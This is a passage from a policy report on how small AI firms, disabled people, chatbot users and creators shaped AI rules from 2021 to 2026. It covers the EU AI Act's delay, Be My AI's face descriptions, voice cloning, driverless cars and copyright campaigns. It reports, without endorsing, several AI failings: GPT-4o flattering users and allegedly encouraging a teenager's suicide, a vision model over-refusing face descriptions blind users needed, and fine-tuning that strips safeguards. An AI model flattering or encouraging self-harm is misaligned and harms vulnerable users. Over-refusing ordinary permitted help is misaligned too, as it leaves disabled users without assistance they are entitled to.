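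The December deal, with its two levels of binding duties, was closer to the Alliance's position than to the three governments'. But DIGITALEUROPE had already attacked a special category for "very capable" models on 23 November, so negotiators were discussing one before the Alliance made its statement. The German AI Association (2023) also wrote about a compromise proposal from the Commission on 30 November. The Alliance's more distinctive request, for outside assessment, would have done more for safety than anything else it asked for between 2021 and 2026, but it failed. Under the Act, the largest developers evaluate their own models and answer to the AI Office, and no independent body has to approve a model before release.

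It also asked to loosen other parts of the Act. In the same December statement, it called for a precise definition of high-risk uses and cited researchers who thought the original definition could cover up to 58% of AI systems. The Commission had expected between 5% and 15%. Narrowing the definition would have removed protection from people whom employers, banks or schools assess with AI.

### Where the 300,000 euros came from

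DIGITALEUROPE claimed that a firm of 50 employees could pay "well over €300,000" to put a single AI-enabled product on the market, attributing the figure to the Commission's own data. Its footnote cites page 153 of the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. The think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone conducted the study in late 2020, before the Commission proposed the Act.

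That page gives a range of 216,000 to 319,000 euros for the first year, so DIGITALEUROPE had quoted the top of the range. The study started from the estimates of one expert, Koen Cobbaert of Philips, for a firm of 100 people launching one medical device. It assumed that about half of most costs are fixed and the other half grows with the number of staff. The total is therefore the fixed cost plus the variable cost multiplied by staff/100. For 50 people, the upper estimate is about 235,600 + 165,800 × 0.5, or 318,500 euros. The study's figures give the following costs for each item.

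| First-year cost for a 50-person firm with no quality system | Low (euros) | High (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up a quality management system, with training and paperwork | 63,000 | 123,000 |
| Setting up an information security system | 23,000 | 23,000 |
| Outside audits and reviews | 60,000 | 88,000 |
| Documenting the product itself | 8,000 | 23,000 |
| One full-time employee to oversee compliance | 62,000 | 62,000 |
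| Total | 216,000 | 319,000 |

Most of the cost is for company-wide systems that a second product could share. A firm that already has a quality management system would pay 159,000 to 202,000 euros. The study also assumed an outside auditor, whereas the final Act lets providers of most standalone high-risk systems, including hiring software, assess themselves. The calculation applies only to high-risk products. *AI Act*, from Ireland's Department of Enterprise, notes that the Commission's own test of the effect on small firms found that most would not be affected.

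Some of the assumptions made the estimate too low. The study priced staff time at 32 euros an hour, which most of the experts at its workshop thought too little for AI specialists. It also left out the sales a firm loses while waiting for certification. Six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the workshop considered Cobbaert's estimates the most realistic. The figure is best read as a rough upper estimate for a firm that starts from nothing and sells a high-risk product.

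A larger cost estimate had caused a dispute two years earlier. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, the think tank that later criticized the open-source exemption, said that a typical small firm deploying a high-risk system would pay up to 400,000 euros. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) replied that he had probably just added 330,000 euros for setting up a quality system to 71,400 for a year's maintenance, and that only firms with no such system would pay in full. That last point is fair, but CEPS was too hard on the addition, because its own study adds the same two numbers to get a first-year total of 401,450 euros for a 100-person firm. Mueller's worse mistake was to apply the cost to firms that deploy a system, when the duty to have a quality system falls on the provider. Commission staff said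 that counting quality systems at all would be "misleading" because most companies that make AI already had one, according to Wired's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021).

DIGITALEUROPE then cited the number as a reason to relax the duties of companies that train foundation models. The number does not support that argument, because the cost study estimated the cost of duties on firms that sell high-risk applications. Relaxing the model makers' duties would not have reduced the 50-person firm's costs, and would have increased them if the Alliance was right about who would end up doing the testing.

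### What the Act gave small firms

The most useful gain for a firm that builds on a model is the right to documentation under Article 53. The documentation must let the firm understand what the model can and cannot do and meet its own legal duties. This does not guarantee that the model is any good, but it answers part of the Alliance's 2022 complaint. Developers of most free open-source models are exempt from providing it. A small legal technology company told Hacker and colleagues that it had "no real insight" into how open-source models were trained, and that this made high-risk uses extremely difficult.

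Small firms also received their own concessions, including priority access to the sandboxes that every member state must provide and permission to write simpler technical documentation. The Act also sets lower maximum fines for them. A large company that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small company the limit is whichever is lower, so a firm with a turnover of 4 million euros risks at most 120,000 euros.

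Several of these concessions match requests in the Alliance's open letter, but helping small firms is so uncontroversial that the match is weak evidence that the Alliance obtained them. The concessions reduce safety little, because firms must still test and supervise their products. Smaller fines weaken the incentive to comply somewhat, but a fine of 15 million euros would close a firm with a turnover of 4 million.

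### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Small firms that fine-tune a model also need to know whether they have to provide such documentation themselves. Under the Commission's guidelines, they do only if their training uses more than a third of the original model's computation.

Suppose the fine-tuner in the furniture shop example starts with an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). If the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, the original training took 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^23 operations. A third of that is 2.4 × 10^23.

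The fine-tuner has 5,000 customer conversations of about 1,000 tokens each. Training on them three times processes 15 million tokens and takes 7.2 × 10^17 operations, one millionth of the original training compute. To become a provider, the firm would have to train on about 5 trillion tokens, far more text than a shop's customers would write. Developers often keep their training compute secret. In that case, the guidelines set the threshold for a model without systemic risk at a third of 10^23 operations, which is still tens of thousands of times more than this firm uses.

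Some companies still found the rule confusing. A BMW representative asked Hacker and colleagues who would be responsible for copyright compliance and cybersecurity after heavy fine-tuning, since only the original developer can handle them. The legal technology company did not know whether adapting a model for each country would create a series of new models, and whether it would then lose the transition period for old ones.

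The rule spares almost every small firm paperwork that it could not usefully produce, but the amount of computation used to change a model is a poor measure of the change's effect. Fine-tuning a model to ignore its built-in safeguards can take as little computation as teaching it about late parcels, and neither makes the fine-tuner a model provider. If the fine-tuned model goes into hiring software, the high-risk rules still cover the product, however little training was done. The start date of those rules therefore mattered much more to small firms.

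### Why the Alliance asked for a delay

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. In October 2025 the Alliance's secretary general argued in *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs* (Toffaletti, 2025) that firms could not prepare for them. European standards bodies had published only 15 of the 45 technical standards the Act needed. By May 2025 only Spain had a regulatory sandbox ready, and Spain had not fully tested it. Eight of the 27 member states had clearly named the authorities that would supervise the market.

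The missing standards matter most to small firms. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the law. Without a standard, it has to interpret phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" itself or pay a lawyer to do it. Toffaletti asked that the high-risk rules apply to small and medium-sized firms no earlier than six months after the standards, sandboxes and guidance were working. He said this would strengthen the Act.

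The Alliance's joint letter *Help Europe Lead in AI* went further than he had, asking the Commission to delay enforcement until August 2027 or six months after the tools were ready, whichever came later, "with particular consideration for SMEs". Read literally, this would give the world's largest companies the same extra time, although the letter said they could absorb the uncertainty.

Interviews for a study by Hacker and colleagues, held in September and October 2025, support the complaint about missing tools. The study drew on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies, associations and civil society groups. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned it, and the German AI Association supported it. Companies mostly endorsed the Act's aims but criticized how the EU was putting it into practice. They described overlapping documentation, unclear risk categories and no authority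 they could turn to with questions. Some avoided high-risk products altogether.

The interviews do not establish that the Act is the main obstacle for European AI firms. Participants also mentioned their dependence on large providers and competitors in countries with fewer rules, and interviews with 15 selected organizations cannot show which of these factors holds companies back most. The head of research at Empion, a recruitment software company, said that the Act might be one of the most significant impediments to innovation in European regulation, but also that its requirements were "by no means unfeasible" and that Empion had begun preparing early.

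She added that while nobody enforces the rules, companies that take them seriously lose out to those that ignore them. This is an argument against delay as much as for it, because companies that started early have spent money that their rivals now need not spend for another year or more. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organization, said that businesses had helped to cause the delays and that it was somewhat hypocritical of them to cite those delays as a reason to reopen the law.

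### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the Act. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) gave the missing standards and authorities as the main reason. The high-risk rules would start six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other tools were available, or twelve months after for AI built into regulated products, but no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The Commission also wanted to extend the concessions for small firms to small mid-caps, which are somewhat above the size limit for small and medium-sized firms. It published no impact assessment, saying the changes were technical.

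A delay that depends on readiness and then allows six months is nearly what the Alliance had asked for a month earlier. Business leaders had also called in the summer for a flat two-year "clock-stop", and the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, was already linking the decision to the state of the standards, according to Pinsent Masons. In September, member states were discussing a pause, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act*. The Commission had also consulted small firms through a panel that drew 106 replies. The Alliance may have been the source of the six-month period, but the delay had enough powerful supporters without it.

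The Alliance welcomed the proposal the same day in its *Digital Omnibus* statement, but complained that simpler rules would not end Europe's dependence on imported digital services. SMEunited, which represents small businesses of all kinds, also welcomed it, according to EUbusiness' *SMEunited commends pragmatic approach in the Digital Package to ensure SME readiness* (2025). In February 2026 DIGITALEUROPE (2026) also called the delay urgent, but warned that rushing to adopt the whole package could leave flaws in the Act for years. It wanted lawmakers to pass the postponement quickly and handle structural reform separately.

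The Council adopted its position on 13 March 2026 and Parliament followed on 26 March, by 569 votes to 45. Both kept the two final dates but dropped the link to readiness, so the dates became fixed. Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reported that twelve hours of talks on 28 April ended without agreement. Conventus Law explains that the negotiators agreed on the delay but not on how the Act should fit with existing safety law for products such as machinery. By then the old deadline was three months away. ACT, another association that speaks for small businesses, warned that a late agreement would leave firms preparing for rules that might change.

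Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. The amending regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have begun. These are the resulting dates:

| Rules | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
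| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking by AI systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The regulation also eased requirements for some categories of business and banned more AI practices, including apps that create fake nude images of people. The law firm Linklaters considered the original simplifications modest and the final ones even weaker, so the delay was the main gain for most firms.

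The Alliance got a longer delay than the minimum it had requested but lost the condition that justified it, because the rules will start in December 2027 even if the standards are still missing. The delay also suspends safety provisions that protect people outside the industry. For 16 months after the original date, the Act does not require the maker of an applicant-ranking tool to check its data for bias or the employer to have somebody oversee it, though data protection and discrimination law still apply. Under Article 111, the high-risk rules generally apply to a system sold before their start date only if its design later changes significantly, so a hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 may never have to comply.

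The Commission said that the proposal would not affect fundamental rights because it left the requirements and the systems they cover unchanged. That description of the text was accurate, but the Commission overlooked the 16-month delay. A delay only for small firms, which Toffaletti proposed in his article, would have addressed the shortage of lawyers and money he described while holding large companies to the original date. The duties of model makers, which the Alliance had wanted to be even stricter, stayed on schedule. The Commission gained the power to fine model makers on 2 August 2026, the day the duties of the Alliance's own members were originally due to begin.

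## Disabled people and chatbot users, 2021 to 2026

Disabled people's organizations had spent two years asking the EU to require companies that make high-risk AI to make it accessible, and this requirement was delayed when the EU postponed its high-risk rules. These organizations are unusual among downstream groups because their members depend on AI more than most people do and also have more to fear from it. A blind person may use an app that describes photographs, a deaf person may follow a meeting through automatic captions, and someone with motor neurone disease may speak through a copy of their former voice. But software that monitors students during exams can mistake a disabled student's movements for cheating, and emotion-recognition software can misread sign language as aggression because signers use their eyebrows and mouths as part of the grammar.

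The American Foundation for the Blind surveyed 194 users of apps that give visual assistance from a human or AI, and 45.4% called the app very important or essential to their daily lives. Only 2.6% preferred AI to human help, while 69.2% said their preference depended on the task.

### What disabled people asked of the AI Act

The European Disability Forum, an umbrella body run by disabled people and their families, advocates for about 100 million Europeans. It welcomed the Commission's proposal in its *EDF Position Paper on EU Artificial Intelligence AI Regulation* (2021), but the proposal left accessibility to voluntary codes of conduct. In April 2022 the Forum and eight digital-rights groups, including Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, published *Ensure accessibility requirements for all AI* (2022), which called for a binding accessibility duty for every AI system, whatever its level of risk.

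They argued that the Act sorts systems by purpose and ignores who has to operate them. In *Ensure horizontal and mainstreamed accessibility requirements for all Artificial Intelligence (AI) systems*, they gave the example of smart home appliances, which would not normally count as high-risk but can be dangerous to someone who cannot use their controls. The European Disability Forum also wanted the EU to ban several uses of AI that the Commission had listed as high-risk, such as deciding who gets a job, a school place or a public benefit.

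The Forum got little of this until the last moment. Its board repeated the demand on 1 April 2023. Agence Europe's *European Disability Forum calls on MEPs to ensure accessibility of artificial intelligence* (2023) reported that on 8 May the Forum publicly asked members of the European Parliament for accessibility duties and a reference to the European Accessibility Act, a 2019 law on consumer products and services. The committees voted three days later. In an interview with the European AI & Society Fund, the Forum recalled persuading the lead negotiators "through hard work and some miracles" about three days before the vote. The Forum was describing its own success, but the dates fit its account. The final AI Act also refers to the European Accessibility Act by name, which makes this one of the easiest changes to trace to a group of users.

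The Forum got a narrower duty than it wanted. On 14 June 2023, when Parliament approved its position for the negotiations with the member states, the European Disability Forum complained that the text covered only high-risk systems, although other systems may become high-risk for disabled people when nobody makes them accessible. It also failed to get most of the bans. Employers and schools may still use AI to assess people, under the high-risk rules. Four clauses of the final Act matter most to disabled people:

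| Clause | What it requires or bans | Where it stops | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(b) | Bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation | The AI must distort behaviour and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | February 2025 |
| Article 5(1)(f) | Bans AI that infers emotions at work and in education | Medical and safety uses remain legal | February 2025 |
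| Article 16(l) | Makers of high-risk systems must meet EU accessibility law | Other AI systems | December 2027, or August 2028 inside regulated products |
| Article 50(5) | Notices that people are dealing with AI must be accessible | Covers the notice, not the rest of the product | August 2026 |

Under Article 16(l), as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 16* reproduces it, a high-risk system must comply with the EU's directives on accessible public websites and on accessible products and services. Software that tests job applicants, for example, would have to work with a screen reader, a program that reads the screen aloud, so that blind applicants can take the test. The AI Act does not impose this duty on the furniture shop's customer-service bot, though the European Accessibility Act may. But if the bot has to disclose that it is a machine, a small icon that a screen reader cannot detect is not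 enough.

The Commission's draft ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covered only systems designed "in order to" distort the behaviour of children, old people or disabled people. The final text also protects people who are vulnerable because of poverty or similar circumstances, and it covers systems that distort behaviour even if they weren't designed to. However, it replaced "physical or psychological harm" with "significant harm", which may be hard to prove for someone who loses a modest sum to a manipulative chatbot.

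Parliament had wanted to ban emotion recognition by police and border guards too, without an exception for medical and safety uses. The exception protects some useful tools but does not mention accessibility. A blind teacher, for example, might use an app to find out how her class is reacting. According to a recital, detecting an obvious expression such as a smile is not emotion recognition, but inferring a feeling from it is. The app can therefore tell her that a boy is frowning. On the text alone, it is doubtful that the app may add that he seems upset, unless her need to know counts as a medical reason.

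### Describing faces to people who cannot see them

Be My Eyes connects blind people to sighted volunteers by video. In March 2023 it and OpenAI began to develop Be My AI, which used GPT-4 to describe users' photographs. A dispute soon arose over descriptions of faces. Jonathan Mosen, a podcaster in New Zealand and an early tester, stopped getting information about people's faces, according to *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*, a New York Times report reprinted in Deccan Herald. In July Mike Buckley, the chief executive of Be My Eyes, demonstrated the app at the convention of the National Federation of the Blind, the largest membership organization of blind Americans, and it blurred the face of the Federation's president. In his speech there, published as *Artificial Intelligence Directed by the Blind* (Buckley, 2024), he told the audience that "we probably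 have to lobby some regulators".

Users were angry well before any regulator became involved. In September 2023 the Be My Eyes app went from blurring faces to refusing any photograph that contained one. David Redmond of Vision Ireland, a sight-loss charity, described arguments "at boiling point" in Facebook groups. He also thought the privacy concerns were real, because the app had once told him someone's name unprompted. On 18 September, Be My Eyes sided with users in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023). It distinguished identifying people, which it said would take longer to resolve, from describing them, which blind people needed in order to check their own appearance or enjoy family photographs. The app was describing faces again the next day.

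Be My Eyes did not explain the sudden repair, but a week later OpenAI gave its reasons for the policy in the *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), its safety report on the model. Testers had repeatedly asked for facial descriptions, and OpenAI was designing safeguards that would let the Be My Eyes product describe people "without identifying people by name". In OpenAI's tests, the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify people. It also refused most questions about sensitive traits such as race.

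This is strong evidence of user influence, because the decision-maker published the request and accepted it. But the testers had help from Be My Eyes, a business partner of OpenAI that wanted a working product as much as they did. They also did not win a change in any law. Both companies had cited privacy law, which posed a concrete risk in some places. Illinois, for example, lets people sue a company that collects a scan of their face without written consent.

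In July 2024 the National Federation of the Blind, in its *2024 Resolutions* (2024), urged Congress and federal agencies to let AI describe scenes, documents and images to blind people "without undue restrictions". It also asked for rules against storing, spreading or misusing those images. The request is unusual because the Federation proposed limits on a tool that its own members depended on.

Descriptions can still be wrong. One tester found that the app listed a dish that was not on the menu. Be My Eyes told users not to rely on it to read prescriptions, check for allergens or cross a street, and let them switch to a human volunteer.

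### Speaking in a cloned voice

Laws against voice cloning usually depend on consent, so they conflict less with assistive use. In 2024 Tennessee, with the support of musicians and record companies, banned the unauthorized commercial use of a person's voice, including imitations made with AI. A woman losing her speech who uses software to copy her own voice has authorized the copy. In July 2024 Jennifer Wexton, a member of Congress with a degenerative brain disease, used a clone of her earlier voice to address the House of Representatives.

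Rules aimed at the technology itself are more likely to restrict disabled people who rely on it. In January 2024 a fake call in President Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters to stay at home. The next month the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone services, ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the law on automated calls, so callers generally need the recipient's prior consent. Read literally, the ruling could cover someone who phones a pharmacy and speaks through a synthetic voice. In August 2024 the Commission proposed an exemption for people with speech or hearing disabilities who use such technology to make calls. The exemption would help disabled callers while keeping the rule in force against fraudsters.

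A company's own safeguards can cause the same trouble. Suppose a voice-cloning service asks each customer to read a new sentence aloud to prove that the voice is theirs. This stops a fraudster who has only a recording, but it also stops a man who lost his speech last year and has only old family videos. Dropping the test would help the fraudster too. The company could instead let a doctor or relative vouch for the man, but this would be slower, and the company would have to pay someone to run the process.

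### Blind passengers and driverless cars

Blind organizations have worked with the car industry for almost a decade. Insurance Journal (2017) reported that the National Federation of the Blind ran radio ads that year as part of a coalition with carmakers, and joined another coalition that represented Ford, Volvo, Waymo, Uber and Lyft. Its members have an interest in self-driving cars because most blind people cannot drive, and many guide-dog users find that drivers refuse to take them. Olivia Norman, who has a guide dog, told the council of Washington, DC, in July 2026 that about half of her Uber and Lyft drivers refused her, although the law entitles her to bring the dog.

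The National Federation of the Blind mostly wants lawmakers to prevent obstacles to the use of driverless cars. In 2024 it objected to state bills that would require a licensed driver in every driverless car. Its *Letter to Senate Commerce, Science, and Technology Committee leaders* (2026) asked for a national framework that would give the industry "regulatory certainty" and for a ban on requiring passengers to hold a driver's licence. The AV Accessibility Act, a House bill, contains such a ban. The Federation and Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, both supported the bill, according to the Federation's *background on the Autonomous Vehicle Accessability Act*.

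Other disability organizations wanted more conditions. A week after the Federation's letter, 19 groups signed the Consortium for Constituents with Disabilities' *Letter for the Record* (2026), including the American Council of the Blind and the American Foundation for the Blind, but not the Federation. They complained that the main House bill on driverless cars, the SELF DRIVE Act, did not address access and safety for disabled passengers. They too wanted to end discrimination in licensing, but they also asked for:

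- binding rules on ramps, wheelchair restraints and accessible controls
- cars that can detect wheelchair users and service animals
- crash reports that record harm to disabled people
- a right to go to court instead of private arbitration

DREDF, a disability-rights legal organization, reported that advocates also proposed that regulators exempt driverless cars from federal vehicle standards only if the fleet includes wheelchair-accessible vehicles.

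A Washington bill to allow driverless taxis from 2028 required an accessible app but did not mention wheelchairs. *Robotaxis could be revolutionary for blind people* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a hearing at which several blind witnesses supported the bill, while some wheelchair users wanted to keep the companies out until they had accessible cars. Washington had already required some traditional taxis to be accessible without applying the rule to Uber and Lyft, and wheelchair users found that service then got worse.

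The American Foundation for the Blind tried to bridge the two positions. In its *July 2026 Written Testimony on DC Autonomous Vehicle Law* (2026), it urged the council to allow the cars but require accessibility from the start. Only 49% of blind riders in the foundation's study had found the vehicles fully accessible, and one was repeatedly dropped far from the destination.

By November the bill's author, Charles Allen, had added a deadline for wheelchair-accessible vehicles. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) also lists a cap of 200 vehicles per company, rules for remote operators and collective bargaining rights for rideshare drivers. Disabled witnesses had publicly asked for the accessibility rule and probably brought it about. But the bill failed in committee that month, and blind passengers still could not use the service. *Amid Questions About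 Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* (Collins, 2026) reports that the debate was about lost jobs and public safety.

### Whether accessibility costs safety

Privacy advocates worry that companies use disabled people as cover for products that endanger everyone else. One example is "Name Tag", a planned feature of Meta's smart glasses that identifies people the wearer looks at. Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* reports that an internal document proposed releasing it at a conference for the blind before offering it to the public. In April 2026 more than 70 organizations, including the American Civil Liberties Union, demanded that Meta drop the plan, according to Biometric Update's *Meta urged to halt facial recognition glasses rollout, disclose law enforcement ties*.

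In *For Meta's Smart Glasses, Access Is An Afterthought*, Aboulafia (2026), who leads a disability-rights project at the digital-rights organization Center for Democracy & Technology, called accessibility a "Trojan horse" in the case of the glasses. She pointed out that the only sign that the glasses are recording is a small light, which blind passers-by cannot see, and quoted the American Foundation for the Blind's verdict that the glasses are "an accessibility tool only by coincidence". She accepted that some blind people find them useful.

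A blind person who wants to know who has walked into the room still has a serious claim to that information, since a sighted person finds out at a glance. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it hoped to offer this some day. Redmond compared the conflict over recognizing faces to one between a guide-dog user and a taxi driver who objects to animals, which the law settled in the blind passenger's favour. The comparison works for description, which tells the user roughly what a bystander would notice, but less well for identification by glasses on general sale, because a stalker can buy the same pair and the person being identified has no way to refuse. A tool that recognizes only people who have agreed to it would meet much of the blind user's need with far less harm to strangers.

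Elsewhere disabled people have often asked for more safety regulation. In the early 2000s blind pedestrians noticed that they could not hear hybrid and electric cars coming. The National Federation of the Blind worked with carmakers and Congress on a law, signed in 2011, that requires the cars to make a sound, and in 2024 it asked regulators to extend the rule to heavy vehicles such as electric buses. At its 2026 convention the Federation urged policymakers to require delivery robots to be accessible to blind people, because robots that move quietly along pavements endanger them (National Federation of the Blind, 2026). Article 16(l) likewise only adds a duty.

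Accessibility reduces safety somewhat when the feature disabled people need is also the one that does the harm. Letting an app describe faces slightly reduces the privacy of the people in the photographs. Removing the human driver ends discrimination against guide-dog users, but it also removes someone who might notice a fault or help in an emergency. How much safety is lost depends mainly on how far the exception reaches. An exception for blind users of one app, with identification still blocked, reduces safety much less than dropping the restriction for everyone, and disability organizations have mostly asked for something close to the narrower exception. Driverless cars are the only case in which a large blind organization has campaigned for a general opening of the market that its industry allies also wanted.

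### Chatbot users and GPT-4o

Unlike disabled people, who had organizations decades before AI arrived, most chatbot users have none, which fits the account of why scattered groups rarely organize. But in August 2025 some of them got OpenAI to restore a model for paying subscribers. On 7 August the company released GPT-5 and removed older models from ChatGPT's menu, including GPT-4o, which many people had come to treat as a friend, writing partner or confidant. Users complained on Reddit and X, many under the slogan "keep4o", and some cancelled their subscriptions. Within a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to let paying subscribers keep GPT-4o, and within a week it was back on their menu. He also promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal.

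The users succeeded because they had to persuade only one company, which could restore the model quickly and stood to lose their subscription fees, and because nobody lobbied against them. A campaign to change a law has none of these advantages. OpenAI did not restore the model for people who used ChatGPT for free.

The protest also raised questions of safety. That April OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much, and the company presented GPT-5 as less prone to this. Later in August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him. In September OpenAI began to switch emotionally sensitive conversations to other models, and some of the same users objected that they were not getting the model they had chosen. They were asking OpenAI to relax, for adults, a safeguard that no law required.

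Their victory lasted six months. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It gave notice, as it had promised, but only two weeks. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though given ChatGPT's size that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead.

Parents led the best-known campaign for a law on companion chatbots, which are designed to act as friends or partners. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, testified for California's SB 243. Governor Newsom signed it in October 2025. The law requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, disclose that the companion is a machine when users could be misled, and remind users they know are minors at least every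 three hours to take a break. On the same day, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on children's use of chatbots that industry groups had advertised against. Many of the people the bills were meant to protect were too young to vote. The parents who spoke for them wanted the companies to do more, while the adults who had fought for GPT-4o wanted OpenAI to interfere less.

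## Creators who use AI and creators who oppose it, 2023 to 2026

Writers, actors and musicians had unions, guilds and trade bodies long before chatbots arrived, so they could organize much faster than the users of GPT-4o. Most of these bodies have campaigned against the way AI companies use their members' work. Creators who like AI tools have organized on a much smaller scale, and technology companies have also campaigned in their name.

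### Using AI, training it and being imitated by it

Suppose a singer has an AI program write the string parts for her album. The program's developer trained it on thousands of recordings, including her earlier albums, without asking her. A stranger then uses another program to release a song in her voice. Each event raises a separate legal question.

| What happens | Legal question | United States | Britain |
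|---|---|---|---|
| She uses the program | Does she own the string parts? | Only what she shaped herself | Yes, if she shaped them; a 1988 rule also protects works with no human author |
| The developer trains on her albums | Did it need her permission? | Depends on fair use, an exception that courts judge case by case | Generally yes for commercial training in Britain; much less clear for models trained abroad |
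| A stranger clones her voice | Can she stop it? | Depends on the state | No dedicated right, though other laws cover some cases |

The same rule can both help and hurt a creator who uses AI. If developers had to license every recording, a musician who uses AI for string parts might earn something from her old albums but pay more for the string parts. Rules on imitation cause less conflict, as they did for disabled people who clone their own voices.

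### What writers and actors won by striking

The Writers Guild of America struck from May to September 2023, and SAG-AFTRA, the union of American film and television actors, struck from July to November. Pay was the main issue in both strikes, but both unions also won terms on AI.

Under the Writers Guild's contract, a studio must tell a writer if a draft it gives her was written by a chatbot, and the draft cannot reduce her credit. She may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio cannot require her to. These terms protect writers who want to use AI as well as those who refuse to. The Guild did not win a ban on training AI with its members' scripts, but it reserved the right to argue that such training is forbidden.

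The actors' contract requires studios to get consent before using a digital replica of a performer, and the request must include a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use. A studio that scans an actor on set and uses the replica in later scenes must pay for the days the actor would have worked. Studios may create synthetic performers, but they must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

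SAG-AFTRA sponsored California's AB 2602, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2024. The law voids a contract clause that lets a digital replica replace a performer's work if the clause lacks a specific description of the replica's intended uses and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union. The union's influence is unusually easy to trace because its own contract already had the wording about a specific description.

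British actors have tried the same approach. Their union, Equity, organized a letter to the producers' association Pact in which actors refused any deal without AI protections. The letter had 1,472 signatures when Televisual reported on it. In December 2025, Equity members voted that they were prepared to refuse digital scanning on set, according to The Guardian's *UK Actors Vote to Refuse Digital Scanning in Opposition to AI* (2025). The vote did not itself start a boycott.

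### Artists who defend AI, and the companies that defend it for them

In September 2023 a group of artists wrote to Senator Chuck Schumer, who was holding a series of forums on AI, and to the rest of Congress. Boucher, one of the signatories, says they wrote the letter with Creative Commons and Fight for the Future, two non-profits that campaign for looser copyright and for digital rights. Creative Commons' *Artists Using Generative AI Demand Seat at Table from US Congress* (2023) lists 191 names. The signatories said that AI made art possible for people who were disabled or lacked money or connections, and that critics caricatured their work as typing in prompts. They acknowledged that large corporations often use technology to exploit artists.

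The signatories asked to take part in the debate but proposed no clause, so their success can't be judged from legal texts. They included Cristóbal Valenzuela and Anastasis Germanidis, co-founders of Runway, which sells AI video tools, but most were individual artists. Opponents replied by circulating Thought for Your Penny's *An Open Letter Against Generative AI*. That month, a separate coalition did make a specific request, warning Congress against new copyright legislation. Its members included the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank behind *Generative AI and Copyright* (2023).

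Technology companies entered the dispute with more money. In June 2024 the trade group Chamber of Progress launched Generate and Create, a campaign to showcase artists who use AI. *Big Tech Launches Campaign to Defend AI Use* (Currier, 2024) quotes a Hollywood Reporter story that names Amazon, Apple and Meta as members of the trade group. Disconnect, a newsletter critical of the industry, also lists Google. On its website, the campaign promises to defend fair use for training "in the courts and in legislatures around the country".

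The campaign treats two of the singer's interests as one. An artist who uses an image generator needs it to exist, but that doesn't mean its developer must be free to train on other people's pictures. Adobe, for example, trained its Firefly generator largely on its own stock library. The campaigners have a better argument on competition, because a small developer that has to buy licences may never enter the market, leaving artists with fewer and more expensive tools.

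Some groups without that financial interest agree with them. In August 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights non-profit, joined Chamber of Progress in a court brief for a case that authors had brought against the AI company MosaicML. They argued in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026) that copyright exists to stop copying, not creative competition. Courts weigh harm to a work's market when they judge fair use, and the two groups did not want "speculative competitive harms" to count.

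The opposing side is much larger. In October 2024 more than 10,500 creative professionals signed a statement calling unlicensed AI training "a major, unjust threat to the livelihoods of the people behind those works". The Art Newspaper (2024) reports that the statement was started by the composer Ed Newton-Rex, who had resigned from Stability AI over its use of copyrighted work. Chamber of Progress replied the same day with *Undermining Fair Use Would Hinder Creativity and Competition* (2024), arguing that a licensing regime would damage creativity and competition.

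The Human Artistry Campaign brings together SAG-AFTRA, the Recording Industry Association of America, which represents record companies, and professional athletes' unions. In January 2026 it launched "Stealing Isn't Innovation", and hundreds of creators signed a declaration that AI companies must seek licences, according to Complete Music Update (2026). The campaign also called for a right to opt out of training, according to the news site techyes. American artists have reason to want an opt-out, since a court may decide that a developer did not need their permission.

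Record companies also have money at stake, because they own catalogues large enough to license. The British government studied the licensing market and found it unclear how much of the income from these deals will reach individual creators.

### The Copyright Office and machine-made work

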